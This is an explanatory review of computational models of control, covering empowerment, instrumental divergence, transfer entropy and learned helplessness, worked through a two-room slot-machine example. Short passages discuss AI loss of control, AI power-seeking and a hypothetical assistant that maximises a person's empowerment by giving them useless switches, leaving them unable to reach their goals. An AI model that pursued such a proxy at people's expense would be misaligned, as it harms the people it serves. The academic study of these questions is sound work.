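# Do people value control for its own sake? Computational models of controllability, choice and flexibility

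## What is control, and what would it mean to value it for its own sake?

In psychology and the theory of decision-making, control is the degree to which an agent's choice of action changes which outcomes occur. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a rat or a computer program. Controllability is the same thing described as a property of the agent's surroundings. For example, a heating dial gives control over the temperature of a room. If the wire behind the dial is cut, the dial still turns but no longer affects the temperature.

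People and other animals like having control. *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) cites experiments in which pigeons, rats, monkeys and humans preferred choosing an action to having one chosen for them, even though the odds and payoffs were equal. This preference is hard to explain with standard economic theory, in which a situation's value depends only on its possible outcomes, how probable each one is, and how much the agent wants it. An agent should therefore be indifferent between two situations that match in all these respects. Either people value something besides outcomes, or the situations are not as alike as they seem.

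The idea that people enjoy having an effect for its own sake is about a century old. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, find it in the work of the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause". Behaviourists then set it aside. Clark Hull derived motivation from four bodily needs (food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain), which left unclear why rats in a 1930 experiment crossed an electrified grid just to reach a new part of a maze. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, explained such behaviour by "effectance", an urge to have effects on one's surroundings. According to the Harvard Department of Psychology's short biography, *Robert Winthrop White*, this made competence a basic human drive at a time when psychoanalysts stressed sex and aggression. Julian Rotter focused on people's beliefs about control rather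 than their desire for it. People with an internal "locus of control" expect outcomes to follow from their own behaviour, while people with an external one do not. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided, which led to research on learned helplessness. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations, which can be computed for a robot without knowing the robot's purpose.

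Effectance, locus of control and empowerment are easy to confuse. Effectance is a desire and locus of control is a belief, so someone can be sure of their control without caring about it. Empowerment measures how much control the agent's situation allows, whatever the agent wants or believes.

### Two rooms of slot machines

A small casino makes the terms concrete. It adapts a gambling task from Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*. A gambler first picks a room and can then play only the two slot machines in it. Each play pays one coloured token, with these probabilities:

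| Machine | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room H, machine H1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Room H, machine H2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Room Z, machine Z1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Room Z, machine Z2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The state is the gambler's situation, such as standing in room H. The actions are the machines the gambler can choose there, and the outcome is the token that drops. A reward function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much the gambler wants it. Here, blue and red tokens are worth $2 each and green tokens are worth $1.

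To find the worth of an action, multiply the reward of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. For H1 that gives 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $1 = $1.70. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, sets out the general rule, which also counts what the agent can earn afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The outcome is the next state, s′; T is the probability of reaching it, and r is its reward. The last term is the value of the best action in s′, multiplied by γ, which gives later rewards less weight. The sum runs over all possible outcomes.

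At these prices, all four machines are worth $1.70 a play, and their outcomes are equally uncertain, each with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The rooms differ in whether changing machines affects the outcome probabilities. Moving from H1 to H2 in room H removes any chance of blue and raises the chance of red from zero to 0.7, whereas the same move in room Z changes nothing. Mistry and Liljeholm use the term instrumental divergence for how much the outcome probabilities differ between the available, freely chosen actions. Room H has a good deal of it by any of the formulas for measuring control, and room Z has none.

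Instrumental divergence is deliberately computed on the tokens rather than their dollar values. In dollars, H1 and H2 are the same gamble today, a 70% chance of $2 and a 30% chance of $1, so a measure of control based on earnings would be zero. If blue rose to $4 tomorrow and red fell to $0, that measure would rise even though the machines had not changed. Liljeholm's 2021 review makes this criticism of older accounts based on contingency, the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome compared with not taking it. Those accounts treated reward as the outcome, and so confused what the machines do with what the gambler wants.

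Other writers do include what a person wants in their definition. Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, define controllability as the extent to which available actions lead "adequately quickly, reliably and cheaply" to desired outcomes. They imagine someone hurrying to a shop before it closes, who can take a bicycle that steers well but is some way off, or a defective one nearby. The chance of arriving in time may be the same, but the better bicycle gives finer control along the way. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They contrast this with much of the AI debate, where "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain an AI system.

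Definitions of this kind are useful for studying success and failure, but not for asking whether people want control for its own sake. Everyone wants to reach desired outcomes, so the answer would be yes by definition.

Research on mental effort uses "control" in a different sense from the one meant here. The theory of the "expected value of control" concerns when it is worth making the effort of cognitive control, which means holding one's attention on a task and overriding habits. A gambler in room Z could concentrate hard and still have no influence over which token drops.

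### Predictability, choice and luck

*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* defines an environment as controllable to the extent that knowing a person's action improves a prediction of the next state, compared with knowing the previous state alone. By this definition, a child who gets dessert only after showing good manners at dinner has some control over dessert. Now suppose a person can press either of two buttons, and both always give a red token. The person can predict the outcome perfectly but has no control over it, because knowing which button they pressed doesn't improve the prediction.

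Someone can also control a thing while making it less predictable. Suppose an infant's kick makes a mobile's regular motion random. The next movement is now harder to predict, but the kick clearly changed what the mobile does. *Infants and Mobiles* criticises common models of controllability because they tend to detect an influence only when an action makes outcomes more orderly.

Control needs both a free choice and actions that differ in their effects. A gambler in room Z can choose freely between the two machines but has no control, because the machines are identical. Experimenters distinguish free-choice trials, on which the person picks the action, from forced-choice trials, on which a computer or the experimenter picks it. In their second experiment, Mistry and Liljeholm added an "auto-play" option, in which a computer alternates between the two machines. When room H is on auto-play,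 tokens of all three colours still drop, but the gambler controls nothing.

Auto-play also separates control from variety. Room H yields three colours and room Z only two, so someone might prefer H for the variety. When the computer plays, H still offers more variety, but the person no longer has control.

*Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) treats choice as the means by which people exercise control and come to perceive it. This is a fair description of ordinary life, where options usually differ, but it means that a liking for free choice is only indirect evidence of a liking for control. A person in room Z may expect choosing to make a difference because it did elsewhere.

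Good results are poor evidence of control because they can also come from luck. On a day when blue is worth $4 and red nothing, a gambler in room Z earns $3.10 a play on average, exactly as much as the best machine in room H pays. If the prices are reversed, room Z pays $0.30 and the gambler can do nothing about it. In most real situations, though, control and good results go together, which makes them hard to separate in experiments. The usual remedy is yoking, in which one subject has control and a partner receives the same outcomes whatever the partner does. *Sense of control buffers against stress* reports experiments whose conditions still differed in reward as well as in control. The paper corrected for reward statistically and left the separation of control from predictability to future work.

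### Four reasons to prefer room H

If the gambler picks room H at the original prices, where every machine is worth $1.70, there are four possible explanations. More than one may apply to the same gambler.

The gambler may want control in itself. In that case the reward function assigns value to control as well as to tokens, and room H is worth something because it lets the gambler make a difference, whatever tokens the machines give. Leotti and colleagues defend a strong version of this view, that the desire for control is innate rather than learned. They point to four-month-old infants who had learned that their behaviour brought a reward. When the experimenters broke the connection, the infants became upset, even if the rewards kept coming. This is suggestive, but four months is long enough to learn that acting usually brings rewards, and the infants may also have been upset because a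 pattern they had come to expect had changed.

Or control may have cached value, a stored estimate that the gambler learned from past rewards and now uses without working out present consequences. Situations in which actions mattered have mostly gone well for this gambler, and room H resembles them. Hull's account of secondary reinforcement is a precursor of this idea. As Ryan and colleagues explain it, an object or event that accompanies the satisfaction of a bodily need becomes reinforcing too, but stops being so unless the pairing recurs from time to time. A taste for control that was learned this way should likewise fade if control no longer brings rewards.

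A gambler who plans for changing wants can prefer room H without valuing control for its own sake. Suppose the prices will change after the gambler commits to a room. There is an equal chance that blue will go to $4 and red to nothing, or the reverse, so the average price of each colour is still $2. In room H, the gambler can play H1 in one case and H2 in the other, earning $3.10 a play either way. Room Z pays $3.10 or $0.30, which averages $1.70. Room H on auto-play also averages $1.70, so the whole advantage of $1.40 comes from being able to switch.

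Mistry and Liljeholm give the everyday example of food and water. After a large meal with nothing to drink, a person wants water, and some hours later the same person may want food again. In an environment where different actions bring food and water, the person can get whichever they want at the time. Planning ahead for what one might want and could then get makes room H attractive only while wants or prices may change. A planner who was certain that blue and red would stay at $2 would have no preference between the rooms.

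Finally, the gambler may simply be wrong, and believe that choosing improves the odds. Leotti and colleagues note that healthy people tend to overestimate their control in games of chance that involve a choice. There is also a subtler route to the same error, which Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, describe. Someone who has tried two machines a few times, and rates the pair by whichever looks better, will on average rate it too highly, since the better-looking machine has probably been a little lucky. A single forced machine gets no such boost. (With the payoffs equal, the error would inflate rooms H and Z alike, so it bears more on the preference for free over forced choice than on the preference for H.)

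Mistaken belief probably doesn't fully explain the preference for free choice. In one of Munuera and colleagues' experiments, participants judged the odds about equally well for free and forced options, but still preferred to choose when the best available odds were equal. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, people gave up rewards to make their own decisions, and their overconfidence did not explain this.

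Munuera and colleagues also list motives that have little to do with control itself, such as curiosity and relief from boredom. If people choose for these reasons, choosing is a means to something else, and they should lose interest in it once they have nothing left to learn about the machines.

Researchers often call control "intrinsically" valuable without saying whether the value is built in or cached from past rewards. Mistry and Liljeholm, for instance, argue that flexible control is essential for maximising reward when wants change, and "as such, may have intrinsic value". This argument bases intrinsic value on usefulness. It is clearer to call control intrinsically valuable only when the agent values it apart from the outcomes it is expected to bring in the case at hand, and did not learn to value it from past rewards.

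Liljeholm uses the term surrogate reward for a quantity that an agent treats as rewarding because it usually goes with real reward. The term covers both cached and intrinsic value. If the gambler learned to treat control as rewarding, its value is cached. If evolution or an engineer built in that response, the gambler values control intrinsically, even though the response was built in because control tends to be useful.

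## How can the amount of control in a situation be measured?

Room H plainly gives the gambler more control than room Z, but less obvious comparisons need numbers. The simplest measure is contingency, usually written ΔP ("delta-P"). For an action a and an outcome o,

ΔP = P(o | a) − P(o | not a)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome when the agent takes the action. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, an animal learns to press a lever for food by estimating these two probabilities.

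In room H, not playing H1 means playing H2. Playing H1 raises the chance of blue from 0 to 0.7, so its ΔP for blue is 0.7. Its ΔP is −0.7 for red and 0 for green. In room Z, every ΔP is 0 if the gambler must play. If the gambler may also sit out, Z1 has a ΔP of 0.7 for blue, because an idle machine drops no token. A contingency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the alternative is playing the other machine or not playing at all.

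ΔP also gives a separate number for each pair of action and outcome. Researchers mostly use information theory to get one number for a whole situation.

### Entropy, bits and empowerment

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as how a fair coin landed. Learning that something unlikely has happened is more informative than learning that something likely has. If its probability was p, the news is worth log₂(1/p) bits. In room Z a blue token is worth 0.51 bits and a green one 1.74 bits. Entropy is the average over the possible outcomes:

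H(O) = Σ P(o) log₂(1/P(o)) = 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits

Entropy, usually written as H with brackets, measures how uncertain someone is before the token drops. It is zero when one colour is certain. The symbol is unrelated to room H.

Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty shrinks when one learns the action:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Suppose the gambler in room H plays each machine half the time, and a bystander sees the tokens but not the machines. Blue, green and red then come up with probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the bystander learns which machine the gambler is playing, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.7 bits. This is because seven tokens in ten are blue or red, and each of these identifies the machine, which provides one bit of information. Green tokens provide none. In room Z, knowing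 the machine doesn't help the bystander predict the token, so the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on how the gambler happens to play. A gambler who plays H1 nine times in ten brings it down to 0.33 bits, although the room is the same. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv avoided this by taking the largest value that any way of playing could produce:

Empowerment = max I(A; O), over all possible P(a)

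Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain empowerment as the capacity of a communication channel. The agent's actions are like messages sent down a noisy line, its later observations are what arrives, and the capacity is the most information the line can carry. In room Z, empowerment is zero. In room H, it is 0.7 bits, the maximum, which is reached by playing the machines equally often. The gambler never has to play this way, because empowerment measures only what the gambler could do.

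Instrumental divergence reaches the same figures by comparing the machines directly. Mistry and Liljeholm compute it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each machine's probabilities lie from the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂(P₁(o)/M(o)) + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂(P₂(o)/M(o)), where M = ½(P₁ + P₂)

For H1, blue contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35) = 0.7 and green contributes nothing, because both machines drop green equally often. H2 gives the same total with red in place of blue, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) expresses empowerment as the same kind of average distance, but with the actions weighted to make it as large as possible. In room H the best weights are equal, so the divergence matches the empowerment.

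### Why transfer entropy needs exploration

Outside a casino, what happens next often depends on what happened before as well as on what anyone does. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, separate the two influences with transfer entropy:

TE = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

S is the present state and S′ the next one. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows only the present state, and the second is the uncertainty that remains if they also know the action. A driver has to consider their own hand movements to predict where the car will go, while a passenger does not. If the tokens came in a fixed cycle whichever machine the gambler played, transfer entropy would be zero, because the gambler could predict each token from the last one.

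In rooms H and Z the last token doesn't predict the next, so transfer entropy equals mutual information. It is 0.7 bits for a gambler who picks between H1 and H2 at random. For a gambler who always plays H1, both entropies are 0.88 bits, so their difference, the transfer entropy, is zero. Someone with only the record of those plays couldn't tell room H from room Z. Ligneul and colleagues found the same thing when they simulated an agent that never explored. It stayed in one preferred state forever, and both entropies fell to zero even though its actions could have changed the state.

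For transfer entropy to be above zero, the gambler's actions must also vary in a way that the state doesn't predict. If the gambler plays H1 after every blue token and H2 after every other token, the last token predicts the machine, and transfer entropy is again zero even though the gambler uses both machines. A person who settles early on a favourite option may therefore have plenty of control, as measured by empowerment, but no evidence of it in their own experience.

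### The chance of getting what one might want

Control can also be measured by how likely the gambler is to get a randomly chosen goal colour from the best machine for that colour. In room H, the chances are 0.7 for blue, 0.3 for green and 0.7 for red, an average of 0.567. In room Z, they are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.333. The room Z average is what a gambler gets with no control, because one machine's probabilities for the three colours always add up to 1. Being able to choose a machine in room H therefore raises the average chance by 0.233.

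Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use chances of this kind to measure a person's power. In its simplest form, the measure is the logarithm of the sum of these chances, which is log₂ 1.7 = 0.77 bits for room H and log₂ 1 = 0 bits for room Z. They prove that the measure is never smaller than empowerment for one-step gambles like these with a fully rational player.

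| Measure | Room H | Room Z |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP for blue, first machine against second | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mutual information, equal play | 0.7 bits | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0.7 bits | 0 |
| Instrumental divergence | 0.7 bits | 0 |
| Transfer entropy, equal play | 0.7 bits | 0 |
| Transfer entropy, always the same machine | 0 | 0 |
| Average chance of a randomly named colour | 0.567 | 0.333 |

The rooms are easy to compare because a gambler in room H can get everything that room Z offers by sticking to H1, and can also get red. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, points out that if one situation's possible futures include all of another's, any measure that never decreases when possibilities are added must rank the first situation at least as high as the second. Such measures can disagree only when each situation offers something that the other lacks.

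### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the casino adds nine more copies of H1 to room H. The gambler can't do anything new, so empowerment stays at 0.7 bits and the average chance of getting a named colour stays at 0.567. But instrumental divergence, with all eleven machines weighted equally, drops to 0.31 bits because most of the machines are now alike. That drop seems wrong for a measure of control, though it may describe what a person notices in a room full of near-identical options. The problem doesn't arise with only two machines, as in Mistry and Liljeholm's rooms.

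Situations are harder to compare when one offers more outcomes but produces them less reliably. Take two new rooms and four colours. Room W has a machine for each colour, which drops that colour 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Room N has two machines, one that always drops blue and one that always drops red. Empowerment is higher in N (1 bit) than in W (0.64 bits). But the average chance of getting a randomly named colour is higher in W (0.7) than in N (0.5), so a gambler who might want any of the four colours should choose W. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, split empowerment into two terms, the diversity of the states an agent can reach and its certainty about which one it will reach. W has lower empowerment than N because its lower certainty outweighs its greater diversity.

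Even the average chance may give too little weight to reliability. In a third room, one machine drops blue or green on the toss of a coin, and another drops red or yellow in the same way. Its empowerment is 1 bit and its average chance is 0.5, as in room N. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, think that someone who chooses between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who chooses between two coin tosses. They therefore raise each chance to an exponent greater than one before adding them up. With an exponent of 2, room N scores 2 and the coin-toss room scores 4 × ¼ = 1. How much weight reliability should get is a judgement about power that can't be settled mathematically.

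Rare dangers are a more serious problem. Suppose one machine gives a painful shock once in a hundred plays and otherwise drops a green token, while the machine next to it always drops green. A player can avoid the shock completely by choosing the second machine, yet the room's empowerment is only about 0.005 bits. Measuring chances instead of bits doesn't help much, because choosing the safe machine only raises the chance of getting through one play without a shock from 0.99 to 1. It helps more to count goals that cover a stretch of time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this with goals such as "never enter the room". The chance of a hundred plays without a shock is 37% on the dangerous machine and 100% on the safe one. Empowerment over the same hundred plays is still only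 about half a bit, less than room H offers in a single play. No measure of this kind reflects how bad the shock is, since that would take a reward function.

How far ahead to look also matters in ordinary cases. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can move in four directions or stay put in a maze of 100 squares. When outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Over five steps, it ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable squares) in the most cramped squares to 5.52 bits (about 46) in the most central ones. Over one step, an agent in a tiny closed room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every square from every other, all squares score the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that this choice of horizon is arbitrary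 and does not account for how much the agent discounts later rewards.

Control over each step can also differ from control over the final result. In Mancinelli and colleagues' task, people steer vehicles that follow the chosen direction with a fixed probability and otherwise move at random. That probability is the same whether the goal is near or far, but the chance of reaching the goal falls with distance. So two people can disagree about how controllable a situation is without either being wrong, if one is judging control over the next move and the other control over reaching the goal.

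### Does it matter which outcomes one controls?

The main objection to information measures is that they count every distinguishable outcome, whether or not anyone cares about it. Suppose each machine in room Z gets a dial that sets which of eight slots in the tray the token falls into. The choice of slot is worthless to the gambler, who still has no influence over the colour. But empowerment rises from zero to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than four times that of room H.

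Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this worry is justified. They imagine an assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person reach any of four goals with certainty, but has an empowerment of only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person could not reach any of the goals. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large.

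They built that case to make the point, so it doesn't show how often the problem comes up. In a fairer test, they generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment and the average chance of reaching a goal ranked about four in five pairs of situations in the same order. That is decent agreement, but the conditions were favourable because every outcome was a possible goal.

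Information measures also don't depend on which action leads to which outcome, so a person can have control in this sense without knowing how to use it. If someone secretly swaps the signs on H1 and H2, empowerment stays at 0.7 bits, but a gambler who trusts the signs and wants blue will never get it.

Defenders of empowerment reply that ignoring goals is the purpose of the measure. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and had not worked out when they might need one. A measure of preparedness has to apply before the agent knows what it is preparing for. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, add that empowerment gives an agent a reason to act even when it has no task. They accept that the measure is a poor guide when the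 goal is known. For example, if the prize lies at a dead end in a maze, an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there.

One could instead build the agent's wants into the measure. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2026), in *The resource elasticity of control*, start from a definition of controllability as the fraction of reward that is controllably achievable. This disposes of the worthless dial, but like any measure based on earnings it changes with the prices of the tokens. (They also make a point that applies to every measure here: control depends on what a person can afford. If H2 cost more than the gambler had, room H would offer no more control than room Z.)

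A compromise is to leave rewards out but choose which outcomes to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor", a rule that picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor picks out only colour, the dial adds nothing and room Z's score returns to zero. Mistry and Liljeholm make the same choice when they compute divergence on token colours. This suits their casino, where the colours are what may gain or lose value. In everyday life nobody specifies which outcomes count, and someone who doesn't yet know what they will want has to guess which ones to include.

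## Why does a spell without control make animals and people passive?

The measures so far describe how much control a situation offers, but behavior depends on how much control an animal or person expects. An expectation formed in one situation can be badly wrong in the next. The best-known evidence comes from Seligman and Maier's experiments on learned helplessness.

### Three groups of dogs

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes the design behind these experiments. Their 1967 study used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the yoked group received the same shocks as a partner in the escape group, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, every dog went into a box where it could end the shock by jumping over a barrier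 across the middle. Dogs from the escape and no-shock groups soon learned to jump, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

The escape and yoked dogs had received identical shocks, but only the escape dogs could control them, so the shocks alone can't explain why the two groups later behaved differently. Maier and Seligman call an outcome uncontrollable when ΔP is zero for everything the animal can do.

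Not every animal became helpless. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly two thirds failed to learn to escape, while the rest escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs, with none in between. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained the difference. Rats became helpless only when the escape task was fairly hard, such as when ending the shock took three lever presses instead of one.

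Hiroto and Seligman (1975) used the same three-group design with people, replacing the shocks with loud tones or insoluble problems. Maier and Seligman describe how a typical student then tackles a series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same order. A student who has not had inescapable noise or insoluble problems sees the pattern after about four anagrams, but one who has just had them fails ten of the first eleven.

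Maier and Seligman concluded that the yoked animals had learned that outcomes did not depend on their actions, and that they expected this to remain true. An animal with this expectation would have less reason to try, and if it did try and succeed, it would be slow to learn that its action had worked.

### Is it helplessness that animals learn, or control?

The three-group result has a possible explanation other than the yoked dogs learning something that the other dogs didn't. A long series of shocks might make any animal passive unless it learns to end them. In that case, too, only the yoked dogs would end up passive. The design isolates the effect of control, but it doesn't show whether lacking control does harm or having it gives protection.

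In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) favour the protection account, reversing what two of them argued in 1976. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn when they have control. Their evidence comes from rats, in which both controllable and uncontrollable shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small brainstem structure whose serotonin-releasing cells cause the later passivity and fear. When a male rat learns that turning a wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and inhibits those cells.

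In one experiment, researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex while rats received escapable shocks. The rats learned to turn a wheel to stop the shocks as fast as usual, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. In another experiment, researchers activated the same region during inescapable shocks, and those rats later escaped well even though they had had no control before. Protection against passivity therefore depended on the brain's response to control rather than on control itself.

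This explanation also fits the timing better. The passivity that follows inescapable shock lasts only two or three days, which is surprising if the animal has learned a general fact about the world. Baratta and colleagues trace the passivity to serotonin receptors that lose their sensitivity and recover within days. The protection from having had control lasts much longer. Young rats that had controlled a series of shocks were still protected against the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later.

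Control didn't protect the rats from every effect of the shocks. Escapable shocks raised stress hormones and reduced the rats' preference for sugar water as much as inescapable ones did, so control does not simply make a shock less unpleasant. Control also didn't protect female rats, although they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. The females relied more on a brain system for habits, which doesn't track whether an action causes its outcome. When researchers gave them a drug that shifted them to the goal-directed system, control protected them too. No one knows whether anything similar holds in women and men.

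### Helplessness as a prior

The work on rats explains how passivity comes about but not whether it could ever be sensible, a question that Bayesian models address. In these models, an agent starts with a prior, which is what it believes before it has evidence from the present situation, and revises it as evidence comes in. A helpless agent starts with the belief that its actions have little influence.

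Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, applied this idea to slot machines. After a person has played a machine N times, the probability they should give to winning prize r on the next play is

P(r) = [α B(r) + N(r)] / (α + N)

N(r) is the number of times the machine has paid r so far, and B(r) is the probability the person would assign to r on a machine nobody has tried. The number α sets how much weight B keeps as results come in. A person with a small α expects each machine to keep paying what it has paid before, which Huys and colleagues treat as a belief in high control. A person with a large α thinks any machine may pay anything and learns little from one result.

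Suppose the prizes run from 1 to 5, all equally likely at first, and a new machine pays 5 on its first play. B(5) is 0.2. With α = 0.1, the chance of another 5 is (0.02 + 1)/1.1 = 0.93. With α = 10, it is (2 + 1)/11 = 0.27, only slightly above the initial 0.2. The case with α = 10 resembles the second harm that Maier and Seligman described, where an action works but the animal learns little from it.

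A large α also removes the reason to explore. In an example from Huys and colleagues, a person has played one machine five times, winning 2 twice and 4 three times. Next to it stands a machine they have never tried. The familiar machine looks slightly better than average, so with one play left anyone should choose it. With two plays left, the formula gives these expected total winnings, assuming the person makes the best choice on the second play:

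| Prior | Try the new machine first | Play the familiar machine first |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (strong belief in control) | 6.66 | 6.39 |
| α = 10 (weak belief in control) | 6.09 | 6.14 |

The person with the strong belief should try the new machine. If it pays 5, it will probably do so again, and if it pays 1, they can go back to the old one. For the person with the weak belief, a good result would be little help in predicting the next play, so they have nothing to gain by experimenting. Both are behaving sensibly given what they believe, but the second person will collect little evidence that could correct their belief if it is wrong.

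This calculation gives control no value of its own. Both people want only prizes and differ only in what they expect. We therefore can't infer from passivity after a spell without control that someone has stopped wanting control, or from vigorous exploration that someone wants it for its own sake.

Huys and colleagues acknowledge that the formula captures only how reliable each machine is. If every machine in a room always paid 3, all of them would be perfectly reliable, but the gambler would have no control. In their second counterexample, an agent can bring about every outcome except the one it cares about, which for the yoked rat is the end of the shock.

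*A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (Huys and Dayan, 2009) gives a fuller account that deals with both problems. It adds prior beliefs about whether different actions can reach different outcomes, and about how much of the available reward the agent can secure by its own actions. Solomyak and colleagues' reward-based definition of controllability goes back to this work. In the room where everything pays 3, choosing secures nothing extra, so the agent has no control, however reliable the machines are. A yoked dog that concludes it can secure very little is right about the hammock but wrong to expect the same in the box with the barrier. Mancinelli and colleagues point out that these separate expectations describe controllability in more detail than a single number does.

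### A casino with a hundred rooms

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan tested the simpler model on 17 healthy people and 15 people with major depression. Each person imagined visiting 100 rooms in a casino and made eight choices in each. A room started with one slot machine, and a new one appeared whenever the person had tried all the others, so there was always an untried machine. Machines gave between 0 and 9 points. In the first 50 rooms they gave points erratically, and in the last 50 they were mostly reliable. This order imitates the move from inescapable to escapable shock.

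Depressed participants were more likely than healthy ones to stay with a bad machine and to leave a good one. The model assigned an average probability of 0.54 to the choices people made, compared with 0.48 for a simple learning rule that doesn't look ahead and 0.37 for guessing. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire behaved more as if they had a low-control prior, and this link was much stronger in the reliable second half, after they had spent time with erratic machines.

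The researchers could classify 83% of participants correctly as healthy or depressed from their choices alone. They recognised 94% of the healthy people and 69% of the depressed ones. Calling everyone healthy would have been right 53% of the time. The improvement isn't all due to beliefs about control, because the classification also used each person's sensitivity to reward, and someone who cares little about prizes has little reason to explore. The researchers estimated this sensitivity partly from a separate card game.

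The groups were small, and the depressed participants were older. Only the healthy participants received money for their winnings, though the questionnaire results held up in an analysis of the depressed participants alone. The study had no comparison group with other psychiatric conditions, so the pattern may not be specific to depression. Every participant went from low control to high control, so it is unclear how much the erratic rooms contributed. Testing that would require a group that started with reliable machines.

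### From one situation to another

An agent can be pessimistic about one slot machine without being pessimistic about slot machines in general, let alone about anagrams. A model of helplessness therefore has to explain why the pessimism spreads. *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013), as summarised by Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, proposes that an agent that has met uncontrollable situations learns about situations in general, and so enters the next one with a pessimistic prior.

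This is ordinary inference from a sample. Someone who has found five restaurants in a town to be bad will expect little of the sixth. The same reasoning may also explain why a third of the dogs were unaffected. If a dog's actions had worked in many earlier situations, one day in a hammock might not change its expectations much. Early experience of control would protect an animal in the same way. It is harder to explain why helplessness fades quickly, unless the animal also assumes that its surroundings change fast enough to make old evidence irrelevant.

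*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* explicitly separates two estimates: the chance of avoiding punishment by acting in a particular context, and the chance of avoiding it by acting in any context. The paper simulates agents that first meet a red cue, where a shock follows 90% of the time whatever they do. They then meet a black cue, where pulling a chain avoids the shock 90% of the time and other actions avoid it only 10% of the time. One agent had 500 trials with the red cue and another had 7,000, because the general estimate should fall further after longer exposure.

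*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people carry such a prior between tasks. In the study, 279 participants played two games online. In one, the player was a waiter walking home with the night's tips who met a robber and could hand over the money or pay a cost to fight. In the other, the player ran a factory and could let a machine break down or pay to attempt a repair. Fighting a particular robber or repairing a particular type of machine had a fixed chance of success, between 8% and 92%, which the player had to learn over four to eight encounters.

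In both games, doing nothing always led to the loss, so the chance of avoiding it by acting equaled the ΔP of acting. A prior about success was therefore also a prior about control.

Suppose a player has a tip of 100 points, and fighting a robber to keep it costs 45. Fighting is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 45%. One player's prior is equivalent to having already fought ten times and won three, so they put the chance at 30% and hand over the money. Another player's prior is equivalent to seven wins out of ten, so they fight. If the robber is in fact easy to beat, the second player soon finds out, but the first learns nothing, because handing over the money gives no information about fighting. Even if forced to fight, the first player would need three wins in a row before their estimate passed 45%.

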